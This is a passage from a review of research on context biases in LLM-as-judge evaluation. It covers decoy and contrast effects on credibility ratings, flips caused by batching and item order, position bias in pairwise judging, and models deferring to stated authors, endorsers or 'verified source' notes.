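A model can also look resistant to a decoy because it already rates the misinformation as so credible that the rating can hardly rise. GPT-4o rated the misinformation near the middle of the scale in the control group, whereas Llama 3.1 70B gave it 4.49 on antibodies. GPT-3.5 with separate prompts gave the same misinformation exactly 5.00 every time, so a decoy could only lower its rating.

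The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is therefore weak. There is better evidence, at least for these three topics, that GPT-4o could identify correct articles and still rate misinformation higher when a decoy appeared beside it.

### How people responded

People showed no overall decoy effect. Their average rating of the misinformation went from 3.95 to 3.98 for the blood-pressure medicines, from 3.68 to 3.62 for hydroxychloroquine and from 3.96 to 4.01 for antibodies. Based on the published figures, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 points for each topic, so an average shift as large as GPT-4o's would probably have been detected.

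However, many participants may never have read the decoy. It came first on the results page, but they didn't have to open it, whereas the models received every article. Liu and He therefore looked at several subgroups.

Among people who opened the decoy before the target, ratings of the misinformation about blood-pressure medicines averaged 4.44, compared with 3.95 in the control group. There was no significant effect on the other two topics. Liu and He described the control group as people who had opened the random article, but its means and standard deviations match those for all control sessions on every topic. Either every control participant opened that article, or the researchers compared a selected group with an unselected one. The latter could bias the comparison, because people who open the first result and then the second may differ from others in how readily they believe what they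 read.

The readers who opened all three articles were in a situation closer to the models'. Their ratings of the misinformation changed by −0.19 on the blood-pressure medicines, 0.00 on hydroxychloroquine and +0.41 on antibodies. Only the last change was significant. GPT-4o's shifts were more consistent, all between +0.33 and +0.49, but the largest human shift was about the same size.

The strangest result appeared when Liu and He split people by prior knowledge. They counted people as having it if they answered "yes" or "no" to an opening question about the topic, and as lacking it if they answered "not sure". On hydroxychloroquine, people with prior knowledge rated the misinformation 3.43 in the control group and 3.97 beside the decoy. Among those without it, the rating fell from 3.97 to 3.40. Liu and He reported a decoy effect in the first group and none in the second, which is correct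 under their definition of a decoy effect but leaves out a highly significant fall. The two changes nearly cancel out, which helps explain why the overall result was close to zero.

A yes-or-no answer shows that someone had an opinion but doesn't show whether it was correct. The decoy may have affected people with firm views differently from people without them, but Liu and He ran 15 overlapping human comparisons, and only four were significant. A single interaction on one topic needs to be replicated before it can support a theory.

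The human participants also saw less difference between the decoy and the target than the researchers intended. On hydroxychloroquine, they rated the decoy 3.40 and the target beside it 3.62. A decoy that readers find almost as believable as the target is unlikely to make the target look much better.

### Forty-five runs are not forty-five people

Liu and He concluded that the decoy effect was more common in models than in people, based largely on how many comparisons were statistically significant. But significance depends on the number of independent observations as well as the size of the effect, and a model's repeated answers are not independent in the way different people's answers are.

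For the GPT and Llama models, the printed t-values fit a test that treated the 180 ratings in each group (45 runs × four queries) as independent. For most of the Claude results, the figures fit about 60 ratings. Repeating a prompt gives a more precise estimate of how one model rates one set of articles, but adds no new articles, topics or models. GPT-3.5's constant 5.00 is an extreme example, because its later runs only repeated the first.

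*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found the same problem in combined votes from LLM judges. Majority voting improves accuracy when judges make independent errors, but one model tended to make the same errors each time it voted, so adding votes helped less than the standard formula predicts.

Human participants differ in what they know, which articles they open and how they use the scale. That variation makes a detected shift more likely to apply to other people, but it also makes shifts harder to detect. A shift of 0.4 could therefore be highly significant in a model but not in a small group of people. The size and consistency of the shifts are better evidence than their statistical significance, and on those measures only GPT-4o clearly stands out.

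### A decoy effect or ordinary contrast?

Liu and He also may not have measured a decoy effect. In the original experiment, the decoy lost to the target but not to the competitor. In the COVID-19 experiment, the decoy was supposed to be less credible than both the target and the correct article, and it had no second attribute on which it could beat either of them. It could make the target look better simply by contrast, like the poor passages in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

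Contrast and a decoy effect predict different ratings for the correct article. Under contrast, a terrible article makes everything beside it look better, so the correct article's rating should rise along with the misinformation's, and a reader choosing between them might choose as before. A decoy effect should raise the misinformation's rating in particular. Liu and He ran their tests only on the misinformation's ratings, so those tests cannot separate the two effects. In their charts, every model still gave the correct articles the highest average rating when the decoy was present.

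*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a stricter way to test LLM judges. Researchers keep options A and B in the same order, replace a third option, C, with D, and count an effect only if the preference between A and B reverses. Using this test on the COVID-19 articles would show whether a decoy ever leads a model to choose misinformation over a correct answer, which matters more to someone using a search engine than a small change in the rating.

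Even contrast doesn't explain all of the results. On hydroxychloroquine, GPT-4o rated the decoy 3.57 in sessions, above both the random article in the same slot (3.06) and the target (3.27), yet the target's rating still rose. Llama 3.1 70B also rated the decoy well above the random article, at 3.53 against 2.57. Both cases show assimilation, because each model gave the misinformation a higher credibility rating when it appeared beside an article the model rated above the random one.

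The control condition adds to the difficulty because the random article was usually more trustworthy than the decoy but was also off topic. Liu and He thought that some models had trouble separating credibility from relevance, so a shift in the target's rating might come from replacing a true article with a false one or from replacing an irrelevant article with a relevant one. As in the threshold priming experiment, no condition left out the extra article, so the results cannot show whether the decoy raised the target's rating or the random article lowered it.

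### Other decoy tests on models

Models do show the classic effect in some choice tasks. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the design from Huber and colleagues to test language models on product choices. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) then used it to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters.

In one of Valkanova and Yordanov's examples, a hospital needs a nurse. The target has three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while the competitor has six and three. The decoy has two and five, so it has less experience than the target in both areas but more than the competitor in patient care. They presented the candidates in every possible order and averaged the results, because order strongly affected the models' choices.

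Adding the decoy made the target more likely to get the job in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five of the six with GPT-4. For the sixth, mechanical engineer, GPT-4 still showed the effect when the decoy had the same degree as the target. The effect was larger on average in GPT-4, and it persisted when the prompt warned about decoys.

Valkanova and Yordanov also tested decoys that were worse than both other candidates, which is closer to Liu and He's set-up. These decoys had little influence on the models' choices. That makes it harder to treat the COVID-19 results as the same phenomenon, although choosing a nurse from a few numbers is quite unlike rating articles. People are less prone to the decoy effect when they taste a drink or look at a photograph of a hotel room than when they compare numbers, so long articles may not reliably produce it in people or models.

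Decoys can also influence models that act on websites. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bösch in which decoys affected which products these agents chose.

Some commercial models give a probability for each option on a list. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) points out that comparing these probabilities across requests assumes they don't depend on which other options were listed. For LLM judges, a related assumption about the odds between two answers can fail.

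*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) had four LLM judges choose the best of three chatbot answers. Some sets of three had answers from two closely related models and one unrelated model. In other sets, an answer of similar strength from another developer replaced one of the related answers. For all four judges, the near-copy lowered the odds of the answer it resembled and raised the odds of the unrelated one. The effect was between 0.07 and 0.14 on a scale where 0 means no change.

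This is the reverse of a decoy effect, but it fits a pattern that Huber and colleagues described in 1982. A new product usually takes most of its customers from similar products, but they found an exception when the new product was plainly worse than one of those products. If LLM judges follow the same pattern when choosing between articles, a second piece of misinformation would help the first only if it were plainly worse. If the two were equally convincing, they would compete with each other, and the correct article would benefit.

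## The view that the cause is grading many items in one prompt

Almost every shift described so far appeared when one prompt contained several texts. This suggests an explanation that doesn't require human-like psychology. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. Its verdict on the twelfth item in a batch of 25 can therefore depend on the other 24 items and the eleven verdicts it has already written.

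Xie and Alanwar, whose paper appeared in October 2026, put this argument in precise terms. An item's context *c* consists of its position in the prompt (its slot), the other items in the prompt (its neighbours) and the order of those neighbours. Write *Yᵢ(c)* for the verdict on item *i* in context *c*. The judge is separable if

*Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′)*

for every item and every pair of contexts. The Cranfield method makes much the same assumption when it treats the relevance of each document as independent of the others. Batching saves money because the instructions appear once per batch instead of once per item, but anyone who does it is assuming that the judge is separable, or close to it.

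One of their examples shows how the assumption can fail. A student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. When the prompt contained only this answer, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, graded it correct with a probability of 0.97. In two random batches of 25, it graded the same answer only partly correct, and in a third batch it graded it correct again. Rewording the instruction did not change the grade in the first batch.

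### How often a new batch changes the decision

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each. The models rated the harm in social-media comments, graded short science answers against a reference answer, and guessed star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews. The researchers turned each grade into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a student's answer is correct or whether a review deserves at least four stars. They divided the items at random into batches of 25 and had each model grade every batch. They then repeated this with two new random divisions and measured the flip rate between divisions.

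Some decisions flip after any trivial change to a prompt, so the flip rate for new batches needs a baseline. Xie and Alanwar measured three. They kept the batches the same and renamed the keys that identify the items, for example from "c0" to "m0". Separately, they reworded the instruction. They also reran the same prompts one at a time, because rounding errors vary with how many prompts a computer processes together. On the harm and answer-grading tasks, these reruns flipped only 0.5 to 2.1 per cent of decisions. The table compares the flip rate for new batches with the largest of the three baselines, in per cent.

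| Model | Harm, new batches | Harm, baseline | Answers, new batches | Answers, baseline | Stars, new batches | Stars, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

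Putting items in new batches changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions about harm and student answers, at least 6.5 percentage points more than the baseline in every case. The effect occurred in answer grading even though the prompt stated that each answer "is graded on its own".

Star ratings were much more stable. The models often changed the number of stars in a new batch, but the rating usually stayed on the same side of the four-star line. Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar set a minimum excess over the baseline that would count as a general effect, and no model reached it on star ratings. They therefore limited their claim to judgments with real ambiguity. They did not test relevance grades, but these probably belong in that group because judges have a lot of discretion in choosing between a 2 and a 3.

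The five models in the table are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion, changed 6 to 15 per cent of their decisions about harm and student answers, which was 4.2 to 9.1 points above the baseline. Size seems to help more against trivial changes than against batching. On a separate sample of comments, renaming the keys changed 24.2 per cent of decisions for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 1.1 per cent for the one with 8 billion. Grading the comments in batches instead of one at a time changed 24.0 per cent of decisions for the smaller model and 12.8 per cent for the larger one. On the main sample of comments, batching changed 17.0 per cent of Qwen3-32B's decisions.

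Smaller batches help a little. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16 per cent of decisions about harm and student answers differed from those made when grading one item at a time. With fifty items, 12 to 23 per cent differed.

### Why agreement with human labels barely moves

A developer who checked these models against human labels would have noticed almost no change from batching. Xie and Alanwar used AUROC to measure agreement with the labels. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen negative one. Batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on the harm and answer-grading tasks, compared with single-item grading.

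A model's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its decisions change, partly because accuracy counts mistakes regardless of which items they are on. Suppose a model grades the same 100 items twice, in different batches, and makes 20 mistakes each time, so its accuracy is 80 per cent both times. No decisions have changed if the mistakes are on the same 20 items, but 40 have changed if the two sets of mistakes have no items in common.

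The other reason is that small changes in a score can flip many decisions. Suppose the model has a hidden score for each item and answers "yes" when the score exceeds a cut-off. Scores vary mostly because the items differ and slightly because the contexts differ. Let *D* be the share of the total variance that comes from the context. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is at the median, so that half of the items pass, then two random contexts lead to different decisions for

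*arccos(1 − D) / π*

of the items. If the context contributes 1 per cent of the variance, *D* is 0.01, arccos(0.99) is about 0.141, and dividing by π gives 0.045. So 4.5 per cent of decisions flip. If *D* is 0.10, the result is 14.4 per cent.

For small *D*, the flip rate grows with the square root of *D*, so ten times the variance produces only about three times as many flips. Variance is measured in squared units, so a context that contributes 1 per cent of the variance moves scores by about a tenth of their overall spread, which is enough to carry many of the items near the cut-off across it. The loss in AUROC is roughly proportional to *D* itself, so it stays small even when many items flip.

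This model of hidden scores is a simplification, but it predicted results well that Xie and Alanwar had not used to fit it. For each language model and task, they counted the items whose decisions differed across six batches. These were 24.5 to 49.9 per cent of items for harm and student answers, and the predictions were off by 0.4 percentage points on average. With fifteen batches, the predictions were 1.8 points too low, perhaps because context matters more for some items than for others.

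When a batch changes a decision, the single-item decision may be wrong. Xie and Alanwar also took majority votes over fifteen batches. When the vote disagreed with the single-item decision, it matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

### Order, position and neighbours

A new random batch changes an item's slot, its neighbours and their order at once. To separate these changes, Xie and Alanwar shuffled whole batches in one condition, which changed each item's slot and its neighbours' order but kept the same neighbours. In another, they kept items in their slots and replaced all the neighbours. In a third, they kept some items in their slots with the same neighbours, but shuffled the neighbours' order.

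Subtracting one flip rate from another gives each part's contribution. For Qwen3-8B on the harm task, completely new batches flipped 14.9 per cent of decisions, averaged over all three pairs of random divisions. Shuffling the batches flipped 12.8 per cent. The difference of 2.1 points, about a seventh of the flips, came from the choice of neighbours. Keeping each item's slot but replacing its neighbours flipped 13.0 per cent, so the slot itself contributed another 1.9 points. The order of the neighbours accounted for most of the rest.

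The same pattern held for the other models. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42 to 69 per cent of the variance in hidden scores between batches, and the slot for 9 to 32 per cent. The estimates for the choice of neighbours were less certain, at 1 to 25 per cent, but a later run that graded every batch in nine different orders narrowed them to 11 to 22 per cent.

The neighbours' small share is compatible with the large shifts in Chen and colleagues' threshold priming experiment. Random batches of 25 comments are much alike, each mixing harmful and harmless comments, whereas Chen and colleagues made their batches as different as possible.

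Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, reached a similar result for relevance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to pick out the relevant documents in a small batch. For each query, they had the model judge one relevant document 30 times in each of three conditions. In the first, they repeated an identical batch, so only randomness in the model's output could change the verdict. In the second, they shuffled the batch, and in the third, they also replaced the other documents with newly drawn ones. The table shows how much the verdicts varied.

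| What changed between trials | Variance, batches of 2 | Variance, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Order | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| Order and neighbours | 0.083 | 0.113 |

In batches of ten, order accounted for 36 per cent of the variance and the choice of other items in the batch for about 9 per cent. In batches of two, order accounted for only 16 per cent. In both cases, over half of the variance came from the model giving different answers to an identical prompt. The model recognized the relevant document only about 27 per cent of the time, so these figures describe a weak judge on hard queries.

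Some of this dependence may be reasonable. Huang and colleagues give the example of a query about the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage explains that otters control sea urchins, and another explains that unchecked urchins destroy kelp but doesn't mention otters. A reader who hasn't seen the first passage may not realize that the second is relevant. A model that uses the first passage to understand the second is not separable, but it may judge relevance better.

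A model whose results depend on the order of the same passages is harder to defend. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) tested models that score 20 passages per prompt. They compared five trained versions with nearly equal ranking quality, within 0.010 nDCG. They shuffled the candidate passages and checked which ones still scored above a fixed cut-off. The sets of passages above the cut-off overlapped across shuffles by 0.66 for the least stable version and 0.84 for the most stable, where 1 means identical sets. Shuffling could also move a passage into a different prompt, so the figures combine the effects of order and neighbours.

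Frohmann and colleagues also distinguish two ways a batch score can differ from a single-item score. The score may vary around its average as the order changes, and the average may differ from the score the passage gets alone. Averaging over many orders can remove only the variation. A shift in the average also appeared in Xie and Alanwar's results, where Gemma flagged 49 per cent of comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31 per cent when it graded them in batches.

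### Earlier texts and earlier verdicts

The model's grade for an item can be influenced by a neighbouring item's text or by the grade the model has already given that neighbour. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped each model just before it wrote a target item's grade, edited the preceding text, and checked which grade the model would now give. They tested 200 targets in each of the harm and answer-grading tasks, placing each target once in the middle of a batch and once at the end.

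The earlier texts and the earlier verdicts both affected decisions about the target. Replacing the verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the texts, changed 7 to 23 per cent of decisions. Replacing the texts and keeping the verdicts changed 9 to 26 per cent. Replacing both changed 9 to 22 per cent, less than the two separate effects added together and often less than either alone. This is probably because a mismatch between texts and verdicts itself changes some decisions, so replacing only one probably overstates its effect in an ordinary batch.

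The content of the earlier verdicts also affected the model's decisions. Lowering them all by one level, where possible, changed 8 to 54 per cent of decisions, and shuffling them changed 5 to 19 per cent. Replacing them with the verdicts that the model gave the same neighbouring items when grading each one alone changed only 2 to 12 per cent.

The first slot provides further evidence, since the model fills it before writing any other verdict. When the researchers shuffled the neighbours of an item in that slot, 4.0 per cent of decisions changed, compared with 9.9 to 11.8 per cent in the other slots they tested. Neighbours can still affect the first verdict because the model reads all the texts before it starts to answer.

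In Yao and colleagues' experiments with refund requests, earlier facts and earlier decisions had opposite effects on later decisions. Xie and Alanwar counted how many decisions changed but did not report the direction of the changes, so their experiment can't show whether the two effects are also opposite in ordinary batches.

### Position in comparisons of two answers

Order also affects which of two answers a judge picks as better. Swapping the order of the answers should not change which one wins. Separability is the wrong standard here, because the verdict on one answer should depend on the other.

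*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that every judge it tested had a strong position bias and that most favoured the first answer. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Shi, Ma and colleagues collected over 150,000 comparisons from 15 judges. They found that the bias was not due to chance, varied by judge and task, and depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers.

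Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran the most extensive recent test, on 21 judges, in March and April 2026 (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026). They had the judges compare each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position differed from one half. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, the difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose one position about 69 per cent of the time. The newest models did not always do best, but Norman and colleagues had turned off the built-in reasoning of several of them, including GPT-5.4, which may have affected the results.

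A judge with no overall preference for a position can still change its verdict when the answers swap places, as long as its errors favour each position equally often. Norman and colleagues therefore also measured the flip rate, which is how often swapping the answers changed the verdict, for 16 of the judges. The median was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and flipped less often on JudgeBench.

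*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) links flips to mistakes. For its four judges, the verdict in the first order matched the reference answer on 60 to 69 per cent of stable pairs and on 47 to 51 per cent of pairs that flipped. A figure near 50 per cent is almost inevitable for flipped pairs, because exactly one of the two verdicts is right and accuracy averaged over both orders must therefore be 50 per cent. The figure for stable pairs is more informative, because it shows that these judges were often wrong even when their verdicts did not change with the order.

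Models differ in which position they prefer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference, choosing the second summary in 68 and the first in 38. On the chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from an even split by only 0.041, so the preference seems to depend on the material as well as the model.

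*ResRank* (2026) attributes the order sensitivity of its own ranking model to the design of language models. As the model processes a list of passages, its representation of each passage can draw on the earlier passages but not on the later ones. The model can therefore compare the last passage with all the others when representing it, but has nothing to compare the first with. This explains why position matters, but it doesn't predict which position a given model will favour.

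### Screening studies for systematic reviews

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tests batching on a practical task that resembles relevance judgment. Researchers writing a systematic review have to decide from titles and abstracts which of hundreds or thousands of papers meet its criteria. Hida and colleagues had two models screen a total of 6,642 candidate papers from five software engineering reviews, both one at a time and in batches of 20.

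Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6 to 26.7 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3 to 14.0 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. For comparison, adding to the single-paper prompt a sentence about how many papers belonged in the review changed 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of Llama's decisions and 0.5 to 6.3 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. Hida and colleagues used only one arrangement of the batches and ran each condition once, so they could not separate the effects of order, slot and neighbours.

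In one review, batching improved Llama's score even though most of the decisions that changed got worse. Hida and colleagues scored the models with F2, which rewards finding relevant papers more than avoiding irrelevant ones. Only 71 of the 2,048 papers considered belonged in the review, and batching raised Llama's F2 from 0.37 to 0.46. Llama included 101 papers that it had excluded when judging them one at a time, but only 29 of these belonged. It also dropped 13 papers that did belong, so 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse.

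In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the papers were relevant, batching raised the share that Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth review, where 53 per cent were relevant, it lowered the share by 25.3 points. Batching also lowered GPT-5-mini's share in that review, by 11.0 points, but there was no consistent trend in the others. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model given 20 papers at once may move towards a middling rate of inclusion. They present this as a pattern and not an established mechanism, since only one review had a high share of relevant papers.

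### A mechanical cause and a human-like pattern

People's ratings show a similar drift towards the middle. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people rate an item partly by its place within the range of items they have seen, and partly by trying to use every category about equally often. A person who screens papers this way would include too many when few belong. The same habit could also produce contrast, because an average passage falls near the bottom of the range among excellent passages and near the top among poor ones.

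The mechanical explanation and the human one are compatible. Batching explains why the model has information about one item available when it judges another, but not what it does with that information. A person who grades a stack of essays also remembers the earlier ones, and that doesn't rule out a psychological bias.

*One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a ranker for product recommendations whose scoring method prevents the order of the candidates from affecting the results. Its success shows that order effects depend on how a model processes a list. But the method would remove these effects whether the model had learned them from people or they were an accident of its design, so it can't show which was the cause.

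The direction of the shifts is better evidence, and it is mixed. If models had simply absorbed one human habit, they should tend to shift the same way on the same items. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, batching made Gemma and Granite flag far fewer comments as harmful, while Qwen3-4B flagged slightly more and GLM-4 about the same number. Different models have also favoured different positions when comparing two answers. People prefer certain positions too, as *JudgeLM* (2023) points out, but this tendency is too general to predict which position a particular model will choose.

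However, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that both OpenAI models showed contrast on nearly every query, and a mere failure to keep items apart gives no reason to expect that. Batching is probably necessary for those results but only part of the explanation.

The batching view predicts that these effects will disappear when a prompt contains a single item, because there are no neighbouring items or earlier verdicts to cause them. Any distortion that remains, such as a change in a credibility rating after someone adds a publisher's name to an article, must have another cause.

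## The view that a judge should take a text's source into account

A judge may be right to change a credibility rating because of the publisher's name. If a national weather service and an anonymous account both post, in identical words, that a hurricane will arrive on Thursday, a sensible reader trusts the weather service more. On this view, a judge that never considered the source when rating credibility would be ignoring useful evidence.

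### When a source label is evidence

Probability theory gives the argument a precise form. A source's decision to publish a claim changes the odds that the claim is true as follows:

*odds after = odds before × P(source publishes it if true) / P(source publishes it if false)*

Suppose the text alone gives even odds that a claim is true. A careful newspaper might have a 60 per cent chance of publishing the claim if it were true and a 10 per cent chance if it were false. The ratio of those chances is 6, so seeing the claim in that newspaper raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. A website that would publish the claim either way has a ratio of 1, so its name should not change the odds.

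Changing a rating because of a source label is therefore reasonable only if the label is informative. Sources with that label must have a different record of accuracy from other sources, and the label must be hard to fake, unlike the word "verified", which anyone can type above a paragraph.

Whether a judge should use the source label also depends on the task. A judge can use the publisher's name to decide whether to believe a passage, but not to decide whether it is on topic. Some prompts combine these judgments. Chen and colleagues told their models to consider trustworthiness when grading relevance, so under their instructions a publisher's name could fairly change a relevance score.

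Finally, the shift has to be proportionate. A source's good reputation should matter most when the judge has little other evidence, and it shouldn't lead the judge to accept a claim that it has strong reasons to reject.

No fixed ranking of sources meets these conditions on every topic. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They generally favour trusting institutions, but note that lobbyists can capture them.

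### Identical texts under different authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested how a stated author affects language models' ratings of a text. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 short position statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated all 4,800 statements under ten conditions. One condition named no author, and the others named an AI model, "a person", or a person from China, France or the United States. Each of the 192,000 ratings used a separate prompt.

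The models rated how much they agreed with each statement, from 0 to 1. In the May 2025 preprint, the average rating without a stated author was above 0.90 for every pairing of writer and judge, which means that the models mostly endorsed the statements. Germani and Spitale describe this as high agreement between models, but the averages don't show that the models gave the same statement the same score. *Science Advances* published the paper in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*.

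When the prompt said that "a person from China" had written the statements, DeepSeek's average rating fell by 6.18 points out of 100, the largest drop of the four models. On three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), DeepSeek's rating fell by 24.43 points and Grok 2's by 14.22. Mistral's fell by 4.51, which was not statistically significant, and o3-mini's by 2.64. A University of Zurich press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, gives a drop of up to 75 per cent for DeepSeek on topics such as Taiwan. That figure is far above these averages, so it may refer to a single combination of writer and topic.

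The models' explanations suggest that the error was to mark down statements that didn't fit the author's country. DeepSeek scored one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 0.85 when the author was described as "a person" and 0 when the author was described as a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 0.95 for "a person" and 0 for "a person from the USA", with the explanation that the proposal didn't match the American system.

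A general bias against Chinese authors doesn't explain all the results. On Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author, and on environmental topics the researchers saw no anti-Chinese bias. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models infer which view the author's government holds and rate a statement lower when it departs from that view. They add that the effect could also have come from developers' later training, which may reward caution on political topics.

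These shifts are hard to defend as a use of evidence. The models were asked how far they agreed, and an author's nationality has little bearing on whether a case for Taiwan's sovereignty is good. If anything, the shift went the wrong way. Someone who argues against their own government's position isn't just repeating the official line, which is usually a reason to take them more seriously. The prompt named the author without explaining why, though, so the models may have treated this as information they were supposed to use.

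Germani and Spitale tested no people, so their experiment can't show whether human readers would do better. The models they tested are also old. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, to rate economic and security policies described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. Approval scores still depended on who was said to support the policy. This is less clearly a bias, because a government's support for a security policy is some evidence about whom the policy would benefit.

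### Endorsements by novices and experts

Professional expertise is more informative than nationality. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added a line stating which answer a person thought was correct. For the medical questions, the people ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Each person endorsed the right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another.

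The next table shows how the endorsements changed the accuracy of two models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, accuracy was 0.543 for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, and 0.623 for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Endorser | DeepSeek, right answer endorsed | DeepSeek, wrong answer endorsed | Gemma 2, right answer endorsed | Gemma 2, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
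| First-year student | −0.127 | −0.019 | −0.083 | +0.024 |
| Third-year student | −0.049 | −0.033 | +0.010 | −0.006 |
| Chief resident | +0.116 | −0.093 | +0.067 | −0.038 |
| Board-certified physician | +0.381 | −0.356 | +0.273 | −0.225 |

Mammen and colleagues call this pattern authority bias and describe it as a vulnerability. But much of it is what a sensible judge would do. Suppose the judge is right with probability *p* and the endorser with probability *q*, and that they make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the odds that the endorser is right and not the judge are

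*q(1 − p) to p(1 − q)*

The endorser is more likely to be right whenever *q* is greater than *p*. DeepSeek was right about 54 per cent of the time. If a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds favour the physician by about 3.4 to 1. A model that followed the physician on every question would be making the best use of its information, but it would still be wrong every time the researchers had the physician endorse a wrong answer. The physicians in the experiment were wrong half the time, but the models could not learn this because they saw each question separately.

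The first row of the table is better evidence of misjudgment. When a first-year medical student endorsed the right answer, accuracy fell by 12.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 8.3 for Gemma 2. (The paper's text describes DeepSeek's change as close to zero, which doesn't match its results.) The student's wrong endorsements did less harm, so these models apparently treated the endorsement as a reason to pick something else. A medical student should do better than a random guess, so the endorsement ought to count slightly in an answer's favour.

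Mammen and colleagues also report that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. However, they took each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the options, without letting it write out its reasoning, so the experiment can't show how such models behave when they reason first. Two of the four reasoning models scored 0.257 and 0.277 on MedQA without an endorsement, little better than guessing among four options. The experiment also had no human participants.

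### Deference to a source and agreement with a user

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tests newer models. Developers already train models not to agree with everything a user says, and Kumar and Chopra wanted to know whether this training also protects against misleading sources. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note endorsing a wrong answer. In one version, the note began "According to the verified source". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

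The second column below shows how many initially correct answers changed to the wrong answer the source endorsed. The last two columns, from a comparison on 1,024 questions, show how many percentage points each note added to the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct answers lost to the source note | Rise in wrong answers, source | Rise in wrong answers, user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 | −3.1 |
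| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | +78.1 | +15.2 |

The user's note almost never changed the answers of GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, but the source's note often did. Neither note had much effect on Gemini-3.1-Pro, although the researchers could extract a clear answer from only about 77 per cent of its responses. The other three models, all open-weight, lost between 45 and 83 per cent of their correct answers when given the source's note, and for one of them, OLMo-2, the user's note had about as much effect.

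In all five open-weight models, a note that offered a wrong answer as a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers, and one that attributed the same wrong answer to a "verified source" changed the most. The models were therefore responding to the claim of authority as well as to the presence of a note.

When no source was given, GPT-5.4 answered about 8 per cent of the questions wrong, so by the calculation above it should defer only to a source that is right more than 92 per cent of the time. A verified source might be that accurate, but this one had no name, and nothing in the prompt showed who had verified it. A web page could include the same claim of verification, so the claim is a poor reason for a model to change an answer it would otherwise get right.

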